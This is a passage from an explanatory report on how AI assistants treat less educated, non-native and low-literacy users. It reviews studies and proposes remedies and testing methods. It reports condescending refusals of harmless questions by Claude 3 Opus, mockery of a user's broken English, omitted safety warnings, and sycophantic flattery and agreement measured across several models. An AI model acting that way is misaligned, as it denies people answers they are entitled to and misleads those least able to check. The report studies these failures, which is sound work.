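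The researchers found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, and in under 1% of those to highly educated users. If the 43.7% also holds for the foreign users alone, Claude refused about one in twenty of their questions in this way. Some correct answers were mocking too, including one that imitated Alexei's broken English to tell him the right answer was a bar graph.

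The accuracy scores count refusals as failures. Across the five biographies of less educated foreign users that have published scores, Claude's accuracy was about 11 points lower than with no biography, and its refusal rate was about 7 points higher. More than half of the lost accuracy may therefore have been refusals rather than wrong answers. A refusal is less dangerous than a wrong answer in one way, because the user knows to look elsewhere. But someone with nobody else to ask still goes without an answer, and may not try again after being mocked.

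### Why would a model treat users differently?

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that the training data may be biased. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the text and human feedback used in training over-represent native English speakers from wealthy Western countries. A model may have been trained on little writing like Alexei's, and it may also have learned people's prejudice that non-native speakers are less intelligent.

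Human raters could be another cause. By rewarding familiar beliefs, they may teach a model to repeat misconceptions to users who seem uneducated. The TruthfulQA results offer some support for this, since GPT-4 and Llama 3 were clearly less accurate for less educated users only on the questions designed to exploit models' weaknesses. But the raters' preferences don't explain why Claude refused harmless questions.

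Caution is a better explanation for the refusals. In one, Claude wrote that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village" and that it did not want to mislead the user by guessing. Training that penalises misinformation could have taught it to withhold answers from people it judged unlikely to understand them.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, tested whether stating a user's identity changes the information inside a model or only its written answers. They trained simple classifiers to tell true answers from false ones using the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B. The classifiers were right 86% to 87% of the time whatever identity was stated, while the accuracy of the written answers varied by up to 3.8 points. This makes it unlikely that the model fails to retrieve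 facts for some users, but biased data, raters and caution could all change what it writes.

The cause may also have less to do with education than it seems. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave six models factual questions along with unrelated user biographies. Claude 3 Sonnet, from the same family as Claude 3 Opus, answered 88% of trivia questions correctly without a biography and 60% with an unrelated one. One of the six models refused to tell an orthodontist which river flows through a gorge called the Iron Gate because, it said, its own knowledge was focused on dentistry. Jimmy and Alexei's biographies mention fishing and old cars, which are rarely relevant to a science exam either, so the irrelevant details may partly explain the worse answers they got.

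To separate the causes properly, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with different data, raters or rules about caution. For now, caution is the best-supported explanation for Claude's refusals, and the cause of the extra wrong answers is unclear.

### Does the gap persist in newer models?

Within the Claude family, Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the first signs of improvement. It answered 92% to 93% of the trivia questions correctly whether or not the prompt included an unrelated user biography. But on expert-level science questions, it was right 49% of the time for users with a low reading level and 54% of the time for advanced readers. The example biography for the low reading level described a young student, so this gap may reflect how the model treats children more than how it treats adults who read with difficulty.

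*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) comes closest to a repeat on current models. It tested five inexpensive models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, each on 100 everyday questions on topics such as health, money and safety. Before each question, the model was given a few stored facts about the user, as it might be in an assistant with a memory feature. Two AI judges checked whether the answer included the two or three points the user most needed.

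Adding that the user had left school at 15 or had a low income made no clear difference for any model. The largest effects were for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which left out a critical point 8 percentage points more often for people with English as a second language and 7 percentage points more often for people with dyslexia. With only 100 answers per model and user description, the experiment could have missed smaller differences, but a drop as large as Claude 3 Opus's would have been obvious.

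Other stored facts had a much larger effect. When the memory contained "Prefers short, simple answers", the share of answers missing a critical point rose from 16% to 64% for Gemini and from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna. Most of these answers did not indicate that anything was missing. Describing the user as anxious and "not good with numbers" also increased omissions in three of the five models, even without a request for brevity. DeepSeek V4 Pro's written reasoning often included an explicit decision to leave things out for such users. In one case the reasoning included a plan to avoid numbers, and the answer omitted the usual 30-day wait before flood insurance starts.

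People who read slowly have good reason to ask for short answers, so they may get less complete ones even if a model ignores their schooling. Whether this harms them depends on how much of a longer answer they would have read. Tomasz never reached the warning in the fourth paragraph of the answer about his boiler, so a short answer without the warning would have left him no worse off, and one that included it would have been much better. Short answers can include such safety advice. Gemini once gave a 23-word answer about where to put a petrol generator that included the advice to place it 20 feet from the house.

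Two other studies do not clearly show worse service. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) found that four models wrote simpler explanations for students from low-income families, in both India and the United States, although the type of school they attended mostly made no difference. Simpler explanations could help students or hold them back. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) found no clear difference by education in how far an AI's voting advice fell short of an expert model's. Equally good advice can help people more if they know less. The least educated voters gained 32% more from the advice than the most educated, measured by how much better the suggested party matched their views than the one they had voted for.

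### Spelling, phrasing and dialect

Tests that vary the wording of a prompt are closer to ordinary use than tests that include a user biography, because few people describe themselves to a chatbot, but everyone reveals something about themselves by how they write.

In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 low-risk medical questions in many versions, in English and Chinese. Some versions used correct medical terms and clear structure, while others asked for the same information in less technical, less organised language. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered nearly all of them, but their answers to the less technical versions left out more key information and offered fewer concrete next steps. Medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers. A multiple-choice audit would have missed this problem because it only checks whether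 a model picks the right option.

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested 34 models on writing tasks such as drafting a message. They took real requests in Chinese and had a model translate them into English of varying quality. They scored each English request from 1 to 4 on aspects such as vocabulary, spelling and punctuation, and development of ideas. For each extra point on an aspect, answers tended to score 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point quality scale. Going from the lowest to the highest score on one aspect would therefore add roughly 0.1 to 0.4 points. For comparison, making a model ten times larger added about 0.2.

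Spelling and punctuation had one of the larger effects, as did how fully the request developed its ideas. Some of the effect of undeveloped ideas is unavoidable, since a vague request gives the model less information. The models rarely copied users' spelling mistakes, but they tended to match a request's weak organisation and limited vocabulary. Someone who asks for help with a job application because they write poorly may therefore get a letter that is grammatical but still not very good.

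Dialect affects accuracy less than some reports suggest. Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used software to rewrite multiple-choice questions in six varieties of English and reported that accuracy fell by up to about 20%. That figure covers only questions the model had answered correctly in standard American English, so its score could not rise. In one test, the smallest model, Gemma 2B, lost 22 points on such questions in Singaporean English. But its accuracy on all the questions in that test was 34% in both Singaporean and standard American English, because it gained as many right answers as it lost. GPT-4o mini usually lost between half a point and three points overall. People of every level of education speak these dialects, so the results tell us more about how models handle unfamiliar grammar than about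 how they answer less educated users.

Stating an identity and sounding like a member of a group can even have opposite effects. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found that two small models refused more often when a user said he was Black, but almost never when the request was in African American English. The answers to dialect requests were also slightly closer to the reference text, though more negative on subjects such as politics and religion. If education works similarly, audits that give models a user's biography exaggerate how often ordinary users are refused. They may also miss information that models leave out when users word their questions plainly.

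### When worse answers meet weaker checking

When a model is already accurate, a small drop in accuracy can greatly increase its error rate. In the test with matched biographies, Claude 3 Opus answered 95.6% of science questions correctly with no biography and 91.7% with the less educated American's. Its failure rate therefore almost doubled, from 4.4% to 8.3%. It rarely refused to answer less educated Americans, which suggests that most of the extra failures were wrong answers.

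The formula for expected harm multiplies that increase by any difference in how people respond. The table uses Claude's failure rates as error rates, and the figures for the user and the people around them are invented.

| | Model errs | User follows the error | Nobody catches it | Uncaught errors per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison user | 4.4% | 50% | 40% | 9 |
| Worse answers only | 8.3% | 50% | 40% | 17 |
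| Weaker checking only | 4.4% | 65% | 50% | 14 |
| Both | 8.3% | 65% | 50% | 27 |

Worse answers alone add about 8 uncaught errors, and weaker checking alone adds about 5. Together they add 18, more than the sum of the two, because the user who checks less well also receives more errors.

*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) argues that in schools, the people who need the most guidance are also the least able to judge its quality. Omissions make this worse, because an answer that only lacks a warning contains no false statement for even a careful reader to spot. When Cahyono had GPT-6 Luna play the user and make a plan from each answer, the missing points rarely led to worse plans, because the model could fill the gaps from its own knowledge. A person who doesn't already know that generators give off carbon monoxide can't do the same and has to rely on the answer.

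## How can an assistant reduce these risks without talking down to people?

An assistant can show its sources, say which part of an answer is doubtful, correct mistakes plainly and write simply for everyone. Showing sources has some of the best evidence behind it, yet people who saw sources still accepted most wrong answers. Several remedies that make people follow fewer wrong answers may also make them reject more right ones. The main experiments recruited either Estonian school students or American adults from online panels, so they don't show what works for people who read with difficulty.

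### Saying how sure the answer is

Statements of uncertainty are meant to show people which answers to check, so they help only if they appear mainly on wrong answers. Suppose an assistant gets 90 of 100 answers right, and people follow 80% of its plain answers and 40% of its hedged ones, whether or not the answers are right.

| When the assistant hedges | Right answers followed (of 90) | Wrong answers followed (of 10) |
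|---|---|---|
| Never | 72 | 8 |
| On 20 answers, including 8 of the wrong ones | 67 | 5 |
| On every answer | 36 | 4 |

Selective hedging prevents about three mistakes but loses about five right answers. Hedging everything prevents only about one more mistake but loses another 31 right answers.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared three remedies in a trial with 400 American adults fluent in English. Participants answered two logic problems from a law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw ordinary advice. A second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, a third saw it with doubtful words highlighted in red, and a fourth saw hints that argued for an answer without stating it.

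The table covers the logic problems, where the advice was right about half the time. It includes only cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer.

| Form of advice | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56% | 34% |
| Reminder to verify | 44% | 29% |
| Doubtful words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| Hints without the answer | 37% | 42% |

Highlighting and hints clearly reduced overreliance. They also seemed to increase underreliance, though this could be due to chance. Only the reminder clearly improved the balance between overreliance and underreliance, and no remedy did so for the jars.

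If highlighting does make users reject right answers, they would reject many of them when the assistant is accurate. Suppose the assistant is right in 90 out of 100 disagreements with a user. Highlighting would stop the user from following about two wrong answers and make them reject about 13 right ones. That is worthwhile only if following a wrong answer is more than about seven times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

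The highlights marked words to which the model had assigned a lower probability as it wrote, and these are not necessarily the claims most likely to be false. A sentence such as "I can't tell you the amount until I know his weight" is more useful, because the reader learns what is uncertain and how to settle it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies of uncertainty statements in chatbots, which also found that some kinds help and others don't.

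The reminder's success is surprising because standard disclaimers had mixed effects in the study of medical chatbots. Bo and colleagues had asked participants not to consult outside sources, so the reminder probably worked by making people think again. That can help with a logic puzzle, but Ines can't work out a country's inheritance law by thinking harder. Bo and colleagues suspect that reminders work best for new users, who haven't yet learned to ignore them. About 30% of their participants rarely or never used chatbots, but they found no clear link between how often people used chatbots and how they relied on the advice.

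### Showing sources and contradictions

Sources give people a way to check an answer. To test whether this works, Kim and colleagues asked 308 American adults eight hard factual questions each, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. Participants saw answers from a fictional assistant that was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither.

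| What came with the answer | Agreed with wrong answers | Disagreed with right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 33% |
| Explanation | 83% | 22% |
| Sources | 68% | 27% |
| Explanation and sources | 77% | 20% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, as a good remedy should. Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a trial run got right. Some participants would have made the same mistake without Theta, but the number is unknown because they did not record a first answer.

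Whether an assistant should drop its explanations depends on how accurate it is. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted the same way, they would have answered about 74% of questions correctly with both explanations and sources, compared with 69% with sources alone. Sources alone produce more right answers only when the assistant is right less than about 57% of the time. Even above that level, sources alone could be the better choice when a mistake would do serious harm.

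Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link and only 45 opened at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. The people who opened links may have been more careful anyway, and most of their answers were still wrong even though the sources were real and generally accurate. Tasks in which people opened a link also took about twice as long.

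That extra work would be harder for Tomasz, the plumber who reads slowly. Margaret, the retired librarian, doesn't open links because she fears losing the conversation. An assistant could show them the sentence that supports its answer in the chat and offer to read it aloud. Kim and colleagues did not test this. It would help only if the assistant chose the right sentence, since a quotation out of context could make a wrong answer more convincing.

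Links can also mislead people who don't open them. Several participants wrote that sources made an answer seem more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers because links were missing. An assistant that attached irrelevant or invented links could mislead people who judge answers this way.

Visible contradictions also made people more cautious. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance and in only three questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference.

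To notice the mistake about Brazil, a reader has to compare two numbers with a fraction given earlier. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. For weak readers, it would be better for the assistant to recheck its answer than to leave them to work out which statement is wrong.

### Asking questions

Asking for missing facts helps because people often don't know which details matter. In the British trial of medical chatbots, many participants left out symptoms at first, and some added them when the chatbot asked. The trial is good evidence that people leave out details, but weak evidence that asking for them helps, because it did not compare chatbots that asked questions with chatbots that didn't.

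An assistant should ask a question only if the answer could change its advice. Each question adds more to read and answer, and a person who gets five may give up before reaching the advice. That would be underreliance, which an experiment that records only final answers would miss. Asking one question at a time, with possible replies to tap, would probably suit people who find typing hard. The health workers who used ASHABot tapped suggested questions far more often than they typed their own. In a possible emergency, the urgent advice should come before any question.

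Asking for the user's own view first is meant to stop people from adopting the first answer they see, since there is some evidence that people defer more when the AI's advice comes first. Everyone in the trial by Bo and colleagues had to answer before seeing any advice, which the researchers describe as a remedy in itself. The group given ordinary advice still followed 56% of the wrong answers that contradicted their own. The trial had no group that saw the advice immediately, so it can't show how much answering first helped.

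Asking users for a guess can also make the assistant's answers worse, because some models shift towards the user's guess. Developers could avoid this by having the model write its answer before it receives the guess.

Asking users for their own answer first suits a student who wants to learn. A parent with a sick child needs help, and "What do you think the dose should be?" would feel like an exam. The question might also leave a wrong number stuck in the parent's mind.

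### Correcting a mistake

Correcting a user's false assumptions addresses sycophancy directly, and the machine-learning students improved their programs far more with a chatbot that did this. But some people reject a right answer because it contradicts what they believe, as one of those students did. The students also understood technical English, and nobody knows whether weaker readers would respond the same way.

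A plain correction states the right fact early and gives a short reason. It doesn't need to start with praise or end with a lecture. Telling a parent "A fever of 39 won't damage his brain" is respectful because it gives them the same information a doctor would get. An assistant that avoids the subject to spare the parent's feelings assumes they can't cope with being wrong.

An assistant can correct people kindly, but training a model to be warm can make it less accurate. Developers who make an assistant friendlier should therefore check that it still corrects people.

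### Plain language and a check of understanding

Plain language mainly helps people use correct answers. In one study, it greatly improved understanding of advice on diabetic foot care, but the readers were students, so this approach has also not been well tested with adults who have difficulty reading.

Simpler wording could make a wrong answer more persuasive, and it doesn't make answers more accurate. Kim and colleagues point out that the qualities that make explanations clear and compelling may also cause overreliance. Plain language is still the right choice for an accurate assistant, because people can't use an answer they don't understand, but developers shouldn't count on it to reduce overreliance.

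Simplifying an answer can remove its caveats. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite left out critical points far more often when a stored note said that the user preferred short, simple answers. But asking chatbots for a lower reading level did not clearly make their leaflets about eye diseases less complete. An answer can be simple without being short. For example, "Don't run a generator indoors, because its fumes can kill you" is easier to read than a sentence about carbon monoxide accumulation, and it keeps the warning.

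An assistant could avoid losing important caveats by first deciding which facts the person needs and then choosing the words. A caveat belongs in the answer if it would change what the person does. In an answer about a child's medicine, that includes how long to wait between doses but not a general remark that every child is different. The important caveats should come early because the person may not read to the end.

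Checking whether the person has understood is harder. It is easy to answer yes to "Do you understand?", and people can think they understand an answer when they don't. Doctors and nurses often ask patients to explain the advice in their own words, a method called teach-back. An assistant could instead ask a question about the next step, such as "What time will you give the next dose?" This sounds less like a test, and a wrong time would reveal a dangerous misunderstanding. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Bo and colleagues tried such a check. Asking would take extra time, and some people would leave without answering.

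### Sending people to someone who can help

Referring people to an expert makes it more likely that somebody catches a mistake, so it can help even someone who believes everything the assistant tells them. But it works only if the person can reach the expert, and nurses rarely answered the questions that ASHABot passed on to them.

A useful referral states whom to contact, how soon and what to tell them. Timing matters because participants in the British trial tended to underestimate how urgent their situation was. Contact details also need checking because a chatbot can give the emergency number for the wrong country.

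Telling people to "ask a doctor" can replace an answer that the assistant could safely give, as when Claude 3 Opus refused to answer a basic question about ovulation. Repeated referrals could also teach people to ignore the urgent ones, as they do with constant alarms. An assistant should therefore answer what it can and keep referrals for questions where a person would add something, such as an examination or a prescription.

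### Teaching people about AI

Developers could also try to teach users to spot errors. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested this with 36 Estonian students in their final year of high school. One group spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, how it fails and how to use it well. The other group read only a general introduction. Everyone then solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong.

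| | General introduction | AI literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 56% | 49% |
| Right recommendations rejected | 19% | 37% |

The literacy text did not clearly reduce overreliance, but it did increase underreliance. Students who had read it rejected an average of about 1.5 of the four correct recommendations, compared with 0.8 in the other group.

The study had so few students that its published figures are compatible with anything from a fall in overreliance of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13. It therefore doesn't show that such training is useless, and Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce overreliance.

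The experiment's design may also explain part of the increase in underreliance. Students had to say whether they would use ChatGPT's recommendation before they could choose their own answer, and ChatGPT's answer then disappeared from the options. A student who clicked "no" to work through the puzzle, and then arrived at ChatGPT's correct answer, could not select it. If the text encouraged students to check for themselves, the experiment would have counted some of that checking as rejection.

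Students who took longer to decide tended to accept fewer wrong recommendations but also reject more correct ones. Slowing people down may therefore make them more sceptical without improving their judgement. The results exclude five students because they spent less than 30 seconds on the literacy text. An assistant's users can also skip a text, and those who find reading hard have the most reason to. A short demonstration of the assistant making a mistake they can recognise might work better for them, but it would need testing.

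### Should an assistant adapt to the user?

An assistant could write plainly for everyone or simplify its answers only for people who seem to need it. The second approach sounds more efficient because experts can use detail that would burden a beginner. In the skin-disease experiment, written reasons helped physicians' confidence match their accuracy but misled lay people when the AI was wrong.

An assistant has to guess who needs help. Suppose that 20 of every 100 users read with difficulty, and 12 of those 20 misspell words in their messages. Another 20 of the remaining 80 also misspell words because they are in a hurry, have dyslexia or are writing in a second language. An assistant that simplifies its answers whenever it sees misspellings will do so for 32 people, only 12 of whom need it, and will miss 8 others who do.

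Writing skill and medical knowledge are different kinds of literacy, so an assistant can't reliably guess one from the other. Ana, the nurse, might misspell a drug's name while typing with one hand, but she needs the full clinical answer. Deepak, the accountant, writes perfect sentences about symptoms he doesn't understand. An assistant that judged them by their writing would give Ana too little detail and Deepak an answer too technical for him to follow.

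A wrong guess may also leave the user with less information. Models already tend to leave more out when people ask medical questions in less technical, less organised language, and a system built to adapt to users' education could do this by design. The user could not tell that someone else had got a fuller answer.

Using plain language with everyone avoids these mistakes and is the safer default. Experts lose a little time if the answer is plain but complete, and they can ask for more detail. First-time users find it much harder to realise that a simpler version exists and to ask for it.

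Plain English won't meet every need. People who can read only short sentences may need speech or pictures, and a well-educated person who struggles with English may need another language more than simpler English. An assistant can offer these choices to everyone without guessing who needs them. It can also adapt to what people tell it, for example by using technical terms with a user who mentions being a pharmacist. The wording, language and format can vary, but the critical facts, the warnings and the assistant's willingness to answer should not depend on how educated someone seems.

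### A parent's question about a fever

Suppose a parent in England sends this message at night: "son 3 feaver 39 gave paracetmol 1 hr ago stil hot. how much more do i giv so it dosnt damige his brain". The parent assumes that a fever of 39°C will damage the boy's brain unless more medicine brings it down. A poor reply might read:

> What a thoughtful question! You're right to want his temperature down quickly. Persistent pyrexia following antipyretic administration may warrant supplementary dosing, subject to the recommended interval. As an AI, I cannot provide medical advice. Always consult a qualified healthcare professional.

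A frightened parent could easily take this as permission to give more. The limit is hidden in "subject to the recommended interval", and the reply never states what the interval is. A better reply would be:

> Don't give him more yet. Wait at least 4 hours after the last dose. You can check this by looking for "4 hours" on the bottle. Never give more than 4 doses in 24 hours, because too much can damage his liver. Call 999 now if he is hard to wake, struggles to breathe, has a fit, or has a rash that doesn't fade when you press a glass on it. A fever of 39 won't damage his brain. The medicine can take about an hour to work. If he still feels unwell after 4 hours, you can give him the next dose on the label. How much did you give him? If it was more than the label says for his age, or he has had another medicine with paracetamol in it, call 111 now, even if he seems well.

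In England, 999 is the emergency number and 111 is the health service's advice line. The table gives the main finding behind each change.

| Change | Supporting finding |
|---|---|
| Corrects the belief about brain damage instead of praising the parent | Students made more progress with a chatbot that corrected their misconceptions |
| Uses short, common words | Simpler wording greatly increased understanding of advice on diabetic foot care |
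| Points to the label | Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers in the experiment by Kim and colleagues |
| Asks how much the boy has had | Many people in the British trial left out important facts |
| Explains whom to call and when | People in that trial underestimated urgency, and standard disclaimers had mixed effects elsewhere |
| Gives full advice despite the spelling | Models left more out when people worded medical questions less technically |

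The third sentence of the poor reply scores about grade 24 on the readability formula for school grades, while "Wait at least 4 hours after the last dose" scores about grade 1.

The label is a better source than a link because the parent already has it and needs to find only two words. The reply also includes when the next dose is allowed, to guard against underreliance. A parent who read only "don't give him more" might leave the boy in discomfort all night. The question comes last because the parent may stop reading once the main worry is settled. If the parent answers, the assistant could ask what time the next dose will be, to check that the parent understood the four-hour wait.

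Each finding in the table comes from a different group of people and a different task, and none shows that the complete reply would work. The complete reply is longer than the poor one, so some parents may not reach the end. A voice assistant might do better to give the first two paragraphs and then pause.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish guidelines on how their models should behave. OpenAI announced the current version of its guidelines on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

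The Model Spec, as quoted in Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, warns that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need its abilities. It also warns that a model risks paternalism if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, but it should leave the decision to the user. The parent in the example could therefore expect a clear warning about a second dose rather than a refusal to discuss it.

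The guidelines address reliance less directly. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should be truthful about their uncertainty and strengthen people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". An assistant that explains why the parent should wait four hours strengthens that ability more than one that only gives a time.

According to Cornelißen's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style rules, leaving style more to users' preferences. That could leave out newcomers, who may not know they can ask for simpler words. Mowshowitz reports that models should use what they know about a user without overgeneralising from it. OpenAI's earlier *Model Spec* (2025) was more specific, saying that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrased the question.

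Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) tells Claude not to flatter people or encourage reliance for its own sake. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, as when someone wants code but doesn't want to learn programming. It also describes paternalism and moralising as disrespectful.

The test of what people would endorse on reflection is sensible but hard to apply to beginners. Ana would happily endorse her reliance on an assistant because she thinks experts have checked its answers, but her endorsement means little until she learns that they haven't. An assistant that follows this test would have to correct such beliefs when they come up, even if nobody asks how it works.

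Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always follow the guidelines. Cornelißen notes OpenAI's statement that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* says that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals".

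## How should assistants be tested with these users?

Developers should test assistants with real first-time and low-literacy users, because neither exam-style benchmarks nor simulated users have predicted well what people do with a chatbot's answers. A trial could show whether these users follow more wrong answers than other users do, and whether sycophancy harms them more. It would need between several hundred and about 3,000 people, many of whom researchers can't reach through online panels.

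### Benchmarks and simulated patients

A test that involves only the model can measure how often it errs, but not the rest of the formula for expected harm.

Bean and colleagues checked whether a model's scores on medical exam questions predict where people using it will struggle. They tested three models on 236 questions about the conditions in their ten scenarios, then compared each model's score for each scenario with the results of the people who had used it. The model's exam score was higher than people's success rate at naming a relevant condition in all 30 comparisons, and higher than their success rate at choosing the right level of care in 26.

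The exam scores were also largely unrelated to people's results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded. Some of this mismatch may be noise, since a few scenarios had few matching questions (six for tinnitus).

The researchers then had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations with the same three models. They told it to act as if it had no medical knowledge and to describe the symptoms in everyday language.

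| | Real people | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | Under 34.5% | 60.7% |
| Chose the right level of care | Under 44.2% | 57.3% |

The simulated patients did better than real people, and their results were a poor guide to which scenarios people would find hard. For naming conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated across scenarios. For the level of care, when simulated patients scored 30 points higher on one scenario than on another, real people scored only about 6 to 10 points higher, and that estimate is very uncertain because there were only ten scenarios per model.

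The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 cases, either all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. A simulation like this can't show that some people fail where others succeed, which is what a test for beginners has to measure.

### Can a model play a beginner?

Other comparisons have found similar problems, though better simulations might come closer to real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote too uniformly and rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity, so the assistants seemed more successful than they were with people.

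The mismatch between results with real and simulated users can be larger for some groups than others. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to use an assistant for tasks such as returning an order. Among Americans, the assistant's success rates with real and simulated customers differed by an average of 12 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 points for those of African American Vernacular English. Some of the mismatch is probably due to chance, because the researchers judged each task's difficulty from only five simulated runs, but that would affect both groups.

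The assistant also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39% compared with 51%), even after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. A developer who tested only with simulated customers would not have seen that difference.

Simulated users are an especially poor way to measure reliance. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, used language models in place of people to repeat an earlier experiment. In the original, 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on strongly worded answers 83% to 90% of the time, depending on the subject, and on weakly worded ones 6% to 15% of the time. One model looked up every answer, while another relied on even the weakly worded answers at least 66% of the time. The model closest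 to the human results differed from them by an average of 22.5 points. These were fairly small, older models, so a stronger one might do better, but a developer would need human results to know that.

Researchers can instruct a model to act like a weak reader, but its behavior will reflect their assumptions about weak readers. *DischargeBench* (2026), a test of assistants that explain hospital discharge instructions, includes a simulated patient with low health literacy. The patient's description includes misreading dosing intervals, hiding confusion by "nodding or agreeing", and responding much better to spoken teach-back than to written instructions. If a developer used this patient to test whether teach-back works, the description would largely determine the result.

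Simulated users are still useful for finding faults cheaply before a trial. If an assistant omits a dose limit when a simulated parent asks about a fever, the developer can fix that without putting anyone at risk. But even if the assistant includes the limit, the developer still doesn't know whether a real parent would find and understand it.

### What sycophancy tests miss

Most sycophancy tests also omit people's perceptions of the replies. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identified five common testing methods, such as asking a model "Are you sure?" after a correct answer or having a second model judge its replies. None of the studies they reviewed measured whether people found the replies sycophantic. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) has since provided a validated measure built from common descriptions and definitions of sycophancy.

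The criticism is fair for flattery, which depends partly on how a reply comes across. It is weaker for agreement with factual mistakes, which most of the machine-learning students didn't notice. A test that only asks beginners what they perceived would therefore miss much of the harm. It should also record what they believed and did afterwards.

Different tests can also rank the same models very differently. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) report that Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a test of agreement with factual claims and the least sycophantic on a test about personal conflicts.

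Klem and Peters' November 2026 study found that results also depend on how researchers reach the model. Researchers usually use an API, a connection that lets a program send questions directly to a model. Most people use a website or app, where the company may add its own instructions, safety checks and memory. A review that Klem and Peters cite found that 96% of 113 sycophancy studies tested models mainly through APIs.

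They sent the same posts about personal conflicts to four models both ways and collected 57,000 replies. They counted four kinds of sycophancy: validating the user, softening criticism, accepting the user's account of the situation, and siding with whichever party was asking. The table combines all four.

| Model | Sycophantic through the API | Sycophantic through the public website |
|---|---|---|
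| ChatGPT-5.3 | 64% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68% | 61% |

Newcomers almost always use the public version, so the usual tests would understate the sycophancy they encounter in three of these four models. DeepSeek was the exception, mainly because its public version sided with both parties to the same conflict 43% of the time, compared with 82% through the API. The combined rates include some replies that people might reasonably welcome, such as gentle criticism. The study didn't test factual mistakes, so the same gaps may not apply to questions about medicine or tax.

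A pass-or-fail test can also miss sycophancy by measuring the wrong thing. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) collected 8,830 replies from eight versions of Gemini to prompts designed to invite agreement or praise. A judge model scored each reply for sycophancy from 1 to 5 and also scored how far it refused the request. The refusal score determined whether the reply passed. About 19% of the replies passed despite scoring 3 or more for sycophancy.

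In one case, a user wanted support for claiming that a home office took up 90% of the house. Gemini's reply was recorded as a refusal even though it included "I can absolutely validate the spirit of your protest". In another, a user claimed to have invented a colour called "Blellow" and asked Gemini to call it a breakthrough. Gemini called the user a visionary. The reply got the worst possible sycophancy score but still passed.

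Beginners whose questions rest on a mistake rarely request anything harmful, so a test that measures refusals would usually show nothing about how an assistant handles those questions. For example, a user who thinks antibiotics will cure his cold needs the assistant to correct him rather than refuse to answer.

Keough's exact figures are less reliable than the examples. The judge was one of the Gemini models under test, and the five people who checked its scores were Keough, three family members and one other person from the same circle. Keough found that a short instruction to challenge false premises reduced average sycophancy from 2.21 to 1.16. But all the prompts were designed to provoke sycophancy, so the audit doesn't show whether the instruction also made Gemini contradict people who were right.

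### What developers report

Developers publish many of their test results in system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) covers the models that became ChatGPT's defaults in August, including for free users. It reports tests of harmful content, mental health conversations, attempts to bypass safeguards, health answers and factual errors. It has no section on sycophancy, and users under 18 are the only group with their own set of tests.

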